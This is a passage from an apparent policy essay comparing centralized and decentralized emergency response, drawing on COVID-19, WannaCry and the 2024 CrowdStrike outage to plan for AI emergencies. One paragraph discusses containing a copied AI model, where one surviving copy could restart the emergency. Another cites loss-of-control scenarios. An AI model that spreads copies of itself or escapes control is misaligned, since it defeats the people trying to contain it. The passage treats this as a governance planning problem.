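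**Diagnosis** often requires combining evidence from different organizations. When outages hit several organizations in November 2026, no single organization could rule out a common cause. Small drug trials had the same weakness until researchers combined them. Shostack and Dykstra suggest that a body such as CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, could collect and share the data, but they warn that limiting the analysis to authorized officials slows it and narrows the range of views. One body could collect the data while many people interpret it.

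**Patching** combines both kinds of task. One team's fix can serve everyone, but each organization then has to install it, and WannaCry spread because many, including much of the NHS, had not. Sending updates automatically from one place solves this problem, but a faulty update can then disrupt many organizations at once. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Shostack and Dykstra cite, without endorsing, an estimate that it affected 674,000 organizations. Releasing an update in stages limits such damage but leaves some users exposed for longer.

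Containing an AI model that has been copied is the clearest case in which a failure in one place can undo the work done everywhere else, because a single surviving copy may be enough to restart the emergency. This is the strongest case for common rules and for a body that can check whether everyone has followed them. A local failure does less harm if other places can isolate it, as border restrictions between Australian states probably helped to do during Victoria's outbreak in 2020.

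The problem also exists within a single government. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues rated, 12 capabilities were each indispensable. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities.

**Allocating experts or computing power** fits neither of Hirshleifer's types, because an expert who helps one agency is unavailable to another. American states had this problem in 2020, when they bid against each other for the same ventilators. In an AI emergency, dozens of governments might call the same few hundred specialists, many of whom work for the companies involved. A shared list of priorities would help, but central allocation can also go wrong, as it did with the American stockpile's masks. Governments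 would be wise to employ a few experts of their own.

### Objections to drawing lessons from COVID-19

Nearly 200 governments responded to COVID-19, but their responses were not independent tests, because they faced the same virus, followed the same news and copied one another. Even perfect data would show only how centralized and decentralized governments handled one respiratory disease. Britain had prepared for influenza and found that its plan did not suit a coronavirus. A government that prepares for an AI emergency resembling COVID-19 could make the same mistake.

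The results of countries' pandemic responses are also disputed. Sweden looks like a failure or a success depending on the measure and the dates, and researchers disagree about how many lives an earlier British lockdown would have saved. The effect of centralization on COVID-19 deaths is too uncertain to apply with any precision to another kind of emergency. It is also easy to pick examples that support either side, such as Taiwan's command center for centralization or Germany's laboratories for decentralization.

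The most serious objection to applying these lessons is that a pandemic and an AI emergency have different causes. Mott, Nurse and Baker-Beall (2023), in *Preparing for future cyber crises*, draw lessons from Britain's pandemic messaging for attacks like WannaCry, but deny that the two are directly comparable. Ransomware attacks have so far been much narrower, shorter and cheaper than COVID-19. A company can also decide not to release a dangerous AI system, whereas governments in 2020 had no such choice about the virus. The evidence in the preceding sections is about responding to an emergency and offers little guidance on preventing one.

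These objections count more against lessons that depend on how the virus behaved, such as how long to close schools or when to close a border, than against lessons about how people behave. Unread warnings, arguments over who pays and officials who punish people for reporting bad news would do harm in either kind of emergency. But a hospital director in Wuhan feared superiors in the city government, while an AI company may fear lawsuits, competitors and a fall in its share price, so the same remedy might not work for both.

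Exercises could provide some of the evidence that COVID-19 cannot. Officials could rehearse the same scenario once with a single decision-maker and once with several, then repeat the comparison for other kinds of emergency. They would also have to act on the results, unlike the American officials who left the mask stockpile nearly empty after the 2019 exercise.
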